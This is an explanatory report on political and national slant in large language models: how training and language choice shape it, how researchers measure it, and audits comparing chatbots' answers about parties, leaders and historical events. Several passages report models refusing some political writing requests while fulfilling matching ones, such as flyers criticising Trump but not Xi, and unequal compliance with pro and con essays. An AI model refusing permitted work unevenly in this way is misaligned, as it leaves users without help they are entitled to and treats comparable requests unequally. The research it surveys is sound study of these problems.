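# Political and national bias in large language models, and whether it carries into the decisions they make

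## How a language model acquires a political slant, and what "bias" means here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People use them to look up political facts and draft essays about governments, and some employers use them to sort job applications. A model's answer to a political question can depend on the language in which it is asked. Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, put the same questions in English and simplified Chinese to GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT. When asked in Chinese whether the Chinese government can represent the will of its people, the model answered yes, but in English it answered that this was unlikely because China has a one-party system and strict control of the media and the internet.

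GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in slant between Chinese and English answers in GPT-4o and Claude. Their rerun on newer systems, *Model Audit*, found it in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Either answer could arise without anyone at these companies writing it or wanting it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) list the human choices that can build a political view into a model, on purpose or by accident: its architecture, the selection of its training text, the later shaping of its behaviour, and the instructions and guardrails around it. The user's choice of wording and language can also affect the answer.

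### From the training text to the user's question

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer's software splits documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It shows the model a run of tokens and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Formally, pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the formula has no term for truth or balance.

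Suppose that eight in ten Chinese-language passages about China's political system call it democratic, and that two in ten English ones do. A model that predicts its training documents well will learn both proportions and which language each belongs to.

Developers take much of this text from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, so whatever shapes the web also shapes the model. Waight and colleagues point to governments that flood the web with coordinated news and to governments that censor the criticism that would otherwise appear beside it. Pricing adds to the effect, since state outlets often give their articles away while independent newspapers charge for theirs. All of this can happen without anyone intending to influence chatbots. Margaret Roberts, one of the study's authors, stresses in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape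 What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Developers turn the base model into a chat model by post-training. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and write rules for its behaviour. In the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A separate model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model toward answers that score highly. The chat model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters liked, or that the developer's guidelines instructed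 them to favour, on politics as well as other subjects. Those guidelines may in turn reflect legal requirements. Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) note in *Echoes of Power* that post-training can introduce or reinforce a perspective, intentionally or not, and that regulation and state policy may influence this stage.

Researchers can look for the stage that produced a slant by questioning the same model before and after post-training, but only if the developer allows it. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, retrain it on chosen text and see what changes. If the developer has also published the base model, outsiders can compare it directly with the chat model. With closed models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders can only send questions and read the replies. So the evidence about causes comes mostly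 from open-weight models, often small or old ones, while much of the evidence about what the public receives comes from closed ones. Researchers have to infer whether the causes they find in open-weight models also explain the slant of closed ones.

Changes to the software between the finished chat model and the user can also have large political effects. Most services begin the conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see, and the company can rewrite it without retraining the model. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it toward the racial politics of South Africa. Waight and colleagues cite this as a case of direct control by a developer.

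Some services also run a filter that can suppress what the model writes. When Pacheco and colleagues questioned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 through its website, they sometimes saw the website cut off an answer partway and replace it with a stock message suggesting another topic. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them elsewhere avoids the website's filter, but not any slant that post-training put into the weights. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and any slant in the pages they find adds to the model's own.

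The language and wording of a question can affect a model's answer. A model tends to draw most heavily on training text in the language of the prompt, so the same model can answer differently in English and in Chinese. Even the script may matter. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) compares ChatGPT's replies to a request about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in northwest China, in the simplified characters of the mainland and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question that takes a side tends to get a different answer from a neutral one, and Buyl and colleagues warn that a model's answers to direct questions about its opinions vary with the exact wording.

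A reader cannot tell from a slanted sentence alone which of these points the slant came from. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, distinguish biases that reflect patterns in a society from biases that come from government censorship. Censorship can reach a model by different routes, and more than one can affect the same model. It can reduce the web text available to developers everywhere, in which case American models should show the slant too, chiefly in Chinese. It can also work through rules that bind the developers in one country, in which case the slant should appear in those developers' models, in English as well as Chinese.

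### Three things people mean by bias

In its plainest sense, bias means departure from established fact. Zhou and Zhang also asked GPT-3.5 whether children with a rural *hukou*, the household registration that ties Chinese citizens to a place, can attend urban public schools. The model said in Chinese that rural children have the same educational rights as urban ones, but in English it described their exclusion from city schools. Researchers can check school rules and enrolment records to see which reply is closer to the truth. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, uses this meaning of bias when it tests chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten provably false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts.

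Errors amount to a slant only when they repeatedly favor the same side. GPT-3.5 also answered, in Chinese, that China has two time zones. This was wrong, since China has one official time zone, but it favored no side.

Many political questions have no factual answer from which a model could depart. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate "is climate change occurring?", which evidence can answer, from "do you favor carbon taxes?", which depends on values. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) use "bias" to mean what checking the data cannot catch, unlike a model's invented facts. That usage nearly excludes bias in the sense of departing from the facts.

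Bias can also mean unequal treatment of comparable cases. To test for it, researchers change only the name of the leader, party or country in a request and check whether the response changes. This test works even when nobody knows the right answer, but researchers must justify treating the cases as comparable, and most of the argument is about whether they are.

Other researchers measure the distance between a model's answers and the opinions of some population, usually by giving the model a questionnaire that people have already answered. Exler and colleagues do something similar with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that scores how well a person's views match each political party's positions. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model that matches the average German voter may be far from the average voter in Texas, and matching either one would not make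 it neutral. Stray and colleagues make the same objection to this whole line of research, noting that nobody argues that the zero point of a political test, or the actual spread of human opinion, is "neutral".

A model's response can be biased in one of these senses but not in others. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, published a test in which researchers asked ten models for political material about various leaders. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers criticising Donald Trump but refused to write them about Xi Jinping. A bare refusal makes no false statement about Xi and expresses no opinion of him to compare with a population's, but the model still treated two matching requests differently. The researchers ran their tests from Australia, where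 Chinese speech law does not apply. This weakens a possible objection from developers that the requests do not match because criticising the leader carries legal risks in China that it does not carry in the United States.

Conversely, a model that repeated a popular misconception would be close to public opinion but factually wrong.

A developer cannot remove bias in every sense at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces this problem to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure (rules that one can justify without taking a moral side), neutrality of aim (no intention to favour any outlook) and neutrality of effect (no outlook gains or loses followers as a result). Rawls argued that institutions cannot satisfy all three together, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A developer that tells its raters to reward even-handed answers may achieve neutrality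 of aim and still release a model that helps one party. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality. Buyl and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing models with one another without judging which are neutral or biased.

The weaker term "slant" is often enough. It means a consistent tendency to describe one side, government or country more favourably than another, and a researcher can establish it without deciding where the neutral point lies. For example, a reader can see that GPT-3.5's reply in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than its reply in English without having a view on whether that government represents its people. A model has a slant if many such pairs of replies lean the same way.

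### Answers and decisions

A person who reads a model's answer can doubt it, ask again in another language, or look elsewhere. This gives some protection against bias, but it is limited. Zhou and Zhang worry that users are more likely to believe a chatbot that presents itself as an objective assistant. Waight and colleagues add that a model separates a claim from its source, so someone who would discount a state newspaper has no reason to discount the same sentence once the newspaper's name is gone.

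A decision directly affects someone. Suppose an employer's software has a model score two hundred job applications and passes the best twenty to a recruiter. The other 180 applicants never see the model's output, so they can't dispute it. Examining one rejection closely would reveal little, since any applicant might have been rejected for ordinary reasons. Someone would have to compare the outcomes of many matched applications to detect a bias. Many uses are only partly decisions, as when a manager reads a model's recommendation and approves it. The more routinely the manager approves, the closer the model comes to making the decision.

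In decisions, bias mostly means unequal treatment, as when two applicants who are alike in everything relevant to the job get different results. Definitions of bias based on fact or public opinion apply less well, because there is seldom an established fact about who deserves an interview, and public opinion about this is usually irrelevant.

A model's answers are not enough to predict its decisions, so researchers have to test the decisions directly. A model that praises a government in an essay might rank that country's engineers no higher than anyone else's, because a résumé gives it other information to use. A model that declines to give political opinions, as its developer intended, might still score people of one nationality lower in a task that doesn't mention politics.

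We therefore need to establish why models' answers about leaders, governments and events vary with the developer's country and the user's language, and whether the same biases affect their decisions about whom to interview, what to pay or which country's firms to favour.

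## Measuring political slant in model answers

Slant is a tendency, so researchers can measure it only by collecting many answers and turning them into numbers. They have to choose what to ask, which kinds of answer to accept and what to compare the answers with, and these choices can change the result about as much as switching to another company's model.

### Questionnaires and voting-advice tests

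The easiest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website weights the answers and turns them into a position on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

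In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked eight models only to agree or disagree with each proposition, and all eight scored as economically left-leaning and socially libertarian. To calculate a score, the researchers take the share of right-wing propositions a model accepts minus the share it rejects, subtract the same figure for left-wing propositions, and halve the result. The furthest left a model can score is −1. Llama 3.3 scored about −0.92 on economics, which is what a model would score if it rejected every right-wing proposition and accepted eleven of twelve left-wing ones.

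These shares count only agreements and disagreements, so a model that declines most questions can still get an extreme score. A model that accepts three left-wing propositions, rejects one and declines twenty has 75% agreement with the left, the same as a model that accepts eighteen of the twenty-four and rejects six.

In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe compared models with real parties using the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice test, for Germany's 2025 federal election. They put each statement a hundred times, in German and in English, to GPT-3.5, Grok 3 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. The models could answer only "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". A party's score is the share of statements on which the model gave the same answer as the party, and a refusal counts as a mismatch with every party. The models matched the Greens and the centre-left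 SPD best and the far-right AfD worst. In German, GPT-3.5 matched the Greens on 84% of statements, the SPD on 76% and the AfD on 26%.

The gap between the Greens and the SPD is three statements. In English, GPT-3.5's match with the Greens was only 58%, but its match with every other party was also lower, down to 11% for the AfD. A shift left or right can't lower a model's match with every party at once. More likely, the model answered "neutral" more often in English, which reduces its match with most parties because they take fewer neutral positions than the models do. The rough order of the parties is therefore more reliable here than the percentages.

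A bigger problem is that questionnaires make a model take positions it would otherwise avoid. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models the Political Compass propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Of the four GPT models, three never picked an option and the fourth did so once. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies and found that 63 argued both sides and only 6 refused outright. Most earlier studies had avoided such replies by adding an instruction to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several such instructions, including a warning that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose.

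They then had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on the same 62 propositions. GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of them, and Mistral's on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any. This fits a tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which survey researchers call acquiescence, but the essay prompts may also have pushed the models toward disagreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-text answers to its multiple-choice items partly because of acquiescence.

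Small changes of wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0. Across ten paraphrases, each model's position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, though both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. This is a fair defence of the direction of the slant but not of its size, and questionnaires that all force an answer may share the same fault.

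### Forced choices and log-odds

In a forced-choice test, the researcher offers two labelled options and asks for the label only. Anyone who can see the model's next-token probabilities can read the strength of its preference from a single run. Suppose the options are two countries, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.18. Considering only these two, the preference is 80 to 20. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

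ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ +1.39

An even split scores ln 1 = 0, and a 20-to-80 split scores −1.39. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73-to-27 split, and a 99-to-1 split scores about +4.6.

The remaining 0.10 of probability in this example belongs to other tokens, some of which may begin a refusal, and the score leaves it out. A model that gave "A" 0.04 and "B" 0.01, and almost always declined to answer, would also score +1.39. Researchers therefore need to report the total probability of the options.

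Companies selling access to closed models rarely expose these probabilities, as *GYROval* (2026) notes. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If all 100 answers favour one country, the other country's count is zero and the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add a half to each count, which gives ln(100.5 / 0.5), or about +5.3.

Models also tend to favour an option because of where it stands in the list. Let *p* be the model's preference for country X in log-odds, and *b* the advantage of being listed first. When X comes first, the researcher measures *p* + *b*. When X comes second, the advantage goes to the other country and the measurement is *p* − *b*. The average of the two is *p*, so the position effect cancels out, and half the difference between them is *b*. Here are three invented models:

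| | X listed first | X listed second | Preference (average) | Position effect (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers X, and the first slot | 80% choose X (+1.39) | 50% (0) | +0.69, or 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Prefers only the first slot | 80% (+1.39) | 20% (−1.39) | 0 | 1.39 |
| Prefers neither | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested only the first order would conclude that the first two models liked X equally.

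According to *GYROval*, researchers disagree about whether models favour an option's position or its letter, such as "A". If country X keeps the letter A when it moves to second place, swapping the order will not cancel a preference for that letter. Keeping the letters in place and swapping only the countries solves this.

A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, and repeating the question in the same order does not reveal this position effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reruns political science studies with a model making the comparisons. An exact replay of 493 comparisons gave the same winner in 98.6% of cases, while reversing the order of the options changed the winner in nearly 9%. The direction of the effect also varied between studies, so a researcher can't correct for it by applying one estimate to all of them.

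Order effects can look like ideology. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always chose the first answer on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social scale, which is clearly authoritarian. Averaging over different orders removes this error, but a model that ignores the content of the questions then gets the same fixed score every time. The smallest model in that study got that score in every condition. A reader unaware of this could mistake the score for a political position.

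Averaging can also hide the fact that a model's answers depend on presentation order and so mean little. The second and third models in the table both average 0, but only the third is unaffected by the order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) raises this problem for current models, and the solution is to publish the results for each order as well as the average. The same study gave eight models 18 choices between pairs of values, such as order and flexibility. Switching from Korean to English reversed between two and six of the preferences, depending on the model.

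### Free text and who judges it

Open-ended questions avoid most of these problems, but someone has to decide which way each answer leans. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to do this. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed participants the answers in anonymous pairs, collecting 180,126 judgements.

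Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats also saw the slant, but less of it than Republicans did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ from neutral by a statistically significant amount. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a rerun on models released by late summer 2025, in which Grok came out furthest left and Gemini was the only major model that did not lean noticeably left.

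This method measures how slanted answers seem to Americans. A reader may find an accurate but unwelcome statement biased, and Hall concedes that a neutral-sounding answer may be wrong. The researchers tried to limit the problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. On that question, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolition, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence, and respondents judged it left-leaning.

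Surveys on this scale are expensive, so most researchers use a model as the judge. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) inserted 212 political issues into writing requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as "write a blog about". A judge model sorted each resulting text into one of five classes, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. The researchers tried 13 models as judges on 500 hand-labelled texts. The best one, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook a text in favour of something for one against it.

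Judging whether a text supports a carbon tax is easier than judging whether it is left-wing. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a judge labels 30% of balanced answers left-leaning and none right-leaning, a model that gives only balanced answers will appear to lean left on 30% of questions. Comparisons between models can still be valid if the judge makes this error equally often for all of them.

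A model may not judge slant reliably when the text comes from its own family of models. Hall criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models to grade their neutrality, and adds that models' ratings often differ from those of American readers. Academic studies can have the same problem. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of the 2026 Swedish election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify texts from six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They have prepared 540 texts for people to check but have not finished the checking.

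### Asking for help on both sides

Researchers can also ask a model for the same help twice, once for each side, and score whether it complies. The Oversight Board, for example, requested protest flyers about Trump and Xi. A large advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to decide where the political centre is.

Comparing the speeches a model writes for rival parties measures slant only if refusals are counted. Suppose a model writes 95 of 100 requested speeches for one party and 60 of 100 for its rival, and the finished speeches are equally persuasive. A judge who reads only the speeches will find no slant, although the model refused 5 requests for the first party and 40 for the second. Refusal counts alone would also miss slant when a model writes both speeches but fills one with caveats.

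In part of their study, Bruinsma and colleagues told each model to write that a proposal was a good idea and, in a separate request, that it was a bad one. The six models followed 97% to 99% of the instructions to argue against a proposal, but only 83% to 93% of those to argue in favour. This difference alone doesn't show a left or right slant, because the proposals include both a meat tax and a rapid expansion of nuclear power. To find a partisan slant, one would have to group the proposals by the side that supports them and compare the rates again.

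### Why audits of the same chatbots disagree

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test based on the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Post asked six models 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. With 30 questions, a single answer changes a model's percentage by more than three points.

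The Post also told the models to use no more than 30 words and to write at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed these conditions one after another. The rerun used OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges, and one judge agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
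|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit has an obvious effect, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. More surprisingly, the instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have an effect. It seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because it calls the answer an essay, and essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

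The last row changes the questions rather than the instructions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes, for example, a question about conquering new territory for resources, where the Post had treated "yes" as the right-wing answer. I put more weight on the third row, which keeps the Post's questions and shows that the Post's instructions accounted for more than half of GPT-5.5's score.

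Giving both sides is also a weak test of neutrality, because a model can present both and still favor the left every time. With the fringe questions removed, the judges in the rerun looked for any preference and found that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. So ChatGPT's answers do lean left, but the Post's figure overstates how one-sided its ordinary answers are.

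The Swedish researchers reached a milder verdict, which their university, Chalmers University of Technology, summed up in the press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (October 2026). Grok was the exception. The researchers combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings, and sent each of the six models the resulting 24,717 requests in Swedish, or 148,302 in all. To calculate a model's position on each proposal, they converted the judge's labels on the neutrally framed texts into numbers from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged them. They left refusals, which made up 0.9% of the texts, out of the average and reported them separately.

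Grok, for instance, wrote 74 texts on a third legal gender: 11 wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. It also refused three times. Its position is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46, which is only mildly negative even though 31 of the 74 texts were completely one-sided.

The researchers then measured the average distance between each model's positions and each party's on 97 of the proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

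This is weaker evidence of centrism than the headline suggests. Each party's position is scored +2, +1, −1 or −2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study fall within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. A model can therefore appear centrist either by writing balanced texts, as ChatGPT's model mostly did, or by writing one-sided texts that suit different parties.

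The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals pull in opposite political directions. These models seem to have argued for whatever the request proposed. The wording of some "neutral" requests encouraged this, such as one for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Grok's answers are harder to explain this way, because it opposed the third gender and supported the repeal (+1.92). It was also more favourable than the others to deporting immigrants for minor offences and to imprisoning children.

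The two audits can both be right, even about the models they share. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave one-sided answers in both. In the Post's test, it had to choose between political positions and usually chose the left-leaning one, while the Swedish requests supplied a proposal, which it usually supported. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. A model like that can be to the right of its competitors in Sweden while still being left of the American centre.

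A model's measured slant depends as much on the comparison group as on the task. On 20 issues in American politics, *IssueBench* found every model it tested closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Bruinsma and colleagues used nearly the same method with eight parties in Sweden, where they note that tax and welfare policies are further to the left than in the United States. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer health care is a left-wing position in the United States, but it would hardly set a model apart from the mainstream in Sweden. The Wahl-O-Mat test differs from both studies because it used older models and accepted only one-word answers, so a model could not present both sides.

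## How descriptions of people and events differ by the developer's country and by language

People often ask a chatbot who someone is or what happened in a war without asking for its opinion. Any slant in the reply lies in the choice of facts and adjectives. Buyl and colleagues tested models with requests of this kind. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. In November and December 2024, they asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Each model answered only in the languages it officially supports.

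### Descriptions of political figures

The researchers took the names from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people born after 1850 with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages. More than half were politicians or military personnel, and the rest included activists, judges, writers and businesspeople.

The researchers scored each description in two steps. They first made a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" (the former intelligence contractor who leaked American surveillance documents). Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, told it that "someone wrote" the text, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to pick one of five labels from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden neutral.

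Presenting the text as a stranger's work made refusals much rarer. But the score depends on both how a model describes a person and how it interprets that description. Using a single judge model for all the descriptions would have avoided this, but that model's political bias would then have affected every score.

The researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 ("very negative") to 1 ("very positive") in steps of 0.25. They used an OpenAI model to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, and discarded refusals and descriptions that did not match. This removed about 14% of the 307,307 responses, and further checks left 257,417.

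To find patterns across thousands of people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign political tags from a list of 61, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. Snowden's tags included support for human rights and criticism of the United States. GPT-4 also tagged him as favourable to Russia, apparently because he became a Russian citizen in 2022. A model that describes whistleblowers favourably would therefore also appear slightly more favourable toward Russia's supporters. Because the tags are the same for every model, a wrong tag cannot create a difference between two models, but it can lead readers to misinterpret a real one. The researchers spot-checked the tags but did not validate them systematically.

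One dimension, from what the researchers call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounts for 54.7% of the variation in these tag scores. Answers in English, French and Spanish fall toward the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian toward the conservative end. The next largest dimension accounts for 11.3% and separates criticism of China from support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

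Across the models as a group, answers in Chinese were more pro-China than answers in other languages. Answers in Russian were more critical of the West, and those in Arabic were relatively favorable toward advocates of free markets.

When the researchers grouped the answers by the developer's region instead, Western models were more favourable than others to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Chinese models were notably harder on people China regards as dissidents. The widest gap was between models from Arabic countries and all the others.

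The researchers also combined the two factors, comparing Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The twenty people whom the American models rated most favourably relative to the Chinese models were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The twenty at the other extreme were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because these are only the largest differences, they don't show how far apart the models usually are. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these models.

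Comparing languages is also difficult because their average ratings differ. Buyl and colleagues found that answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive on average, while answers in Russian were the least positive. The list of names may have favoured people whom Arabic and Chinese texts admire. Alternatively, "very positive" in Chinese may mean what "positive" means in English, much as survey respondents in some countries give more polite answers. Subtracting the average difference would not solve this. Every model rated Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis, "very positive", so lowering only his Chinese scores would create a false difference between languages. The researchers therefore looked at which people and tags rose or fell relative to the rest.

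### Approval of world leaders in English and Mandarin

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) measured how eight models rate the current leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader "can get things done". The models answered on a four-point scale, in English and in Mandarin.

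The researchers converted each answer *x*, from 1 to 4, into a score *s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5, which runs from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). Each step on the answer scale changes the score by 0.67. They classified countries as democratic or authoritarian using data from V-Dem, a research institute that rates political systems, and averaged the scores for each group of leaders.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English → Mandarin | Democratic leaders, English → Mandarin | Democratic advantage, English → Mandarin |
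|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 → 0.05 | −0.01 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 → −0.01 | 0.19 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.12 |
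| Ministral-8B | −0.21 → 0.28 | −0.02 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.04 |

(The last column uses the unrounded scores. Claude and Grok refused often, which makes their rows less reliable.)

Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin with all eight models, by an average of 0.17, or about a quarter of a step on the answer scale. But democratic leaders also scored higher with six of the eight, and their average rise was 0.10. More than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders may therefore reflect generally more favorable answers in Mandarin, like those Buyl and colleagues found in Chinese. The narrower gap between authoritarian and democratic leaders is better evidence of a political difference. It narrowed with six models and widened very slightly with Gemini and Grok.

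Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave the models an adapted version of the F-scale, a questionnaire from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes. Its 30 statements include "An insult to our honor should always be punished". All eight models agreed more strongly in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, at 3.86 out of 6 in Mandarin, which is close to the average of 3.84 among people in the 1950s. But the score is the average agreement with the statements, so a model that agrees more readily with any statement in Mandarin would also score higher.

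In another test, researchers asked each language model to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the people named were political figures, and 35.9% of those were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the percentages were 45.3% and 42.0%. Authoritarian political figures therefore made up about 14% of all the role models in English and 19% in Mandarin. Claude named Fidel Castro for Cuba, and Gemini named Bashar al-Assad for Syria. Seven of the eight language models named a larger share of authoritarian figures in Mandarin. The exception was Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Warmth or agreeableness can't easily explain the difference between languages, because the test gave the models nothing to rate or agree with.

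The models may have understood "role model" to mean someone historically important. When the researchers added a definition that required socially beneficial qualities, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify which figures were authoritarian, and two people who checked a sample of 100 found its classifications plausible.

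Language affects more than models' opinions of people. The University of Pennsylvania's *Evaluating Geopolitical Biases in LLMs* describes a dataset of questions in 48 languages about disputed territories. Researchers used it to show that popular models answer inconsistently when asked in the rival claimants' languages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that state-aligned Chinese text or translation effects may explain the pattern in Mandarin, but their tests cannot distinguish between the two.

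### Rival accounts of the same event

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested whether models side with particular countries in disputes about history. They collected 109 events, each involving two of four countries: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. For each event they wrote a short neutral description and an account from each country's point of view. They used other language models to draft some of these texts, then edited the drafts.

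In the neutral description of the Greek Civil War of 1946 to 1949, the Greek government fought the military branch of the Greek Communist Party and won. In the American account, the United States gave crucial support to a government defending democracy and stability, as part of the Truman Doctrine of resisting communism. In the Soviet account, a popular movement sought self-determination while Western powers interfered in the affairs of the Greek people. The model receives both accounts without country labels and either picks one as correct or answers that both are equally correct, or that both are incorrect or misleading.

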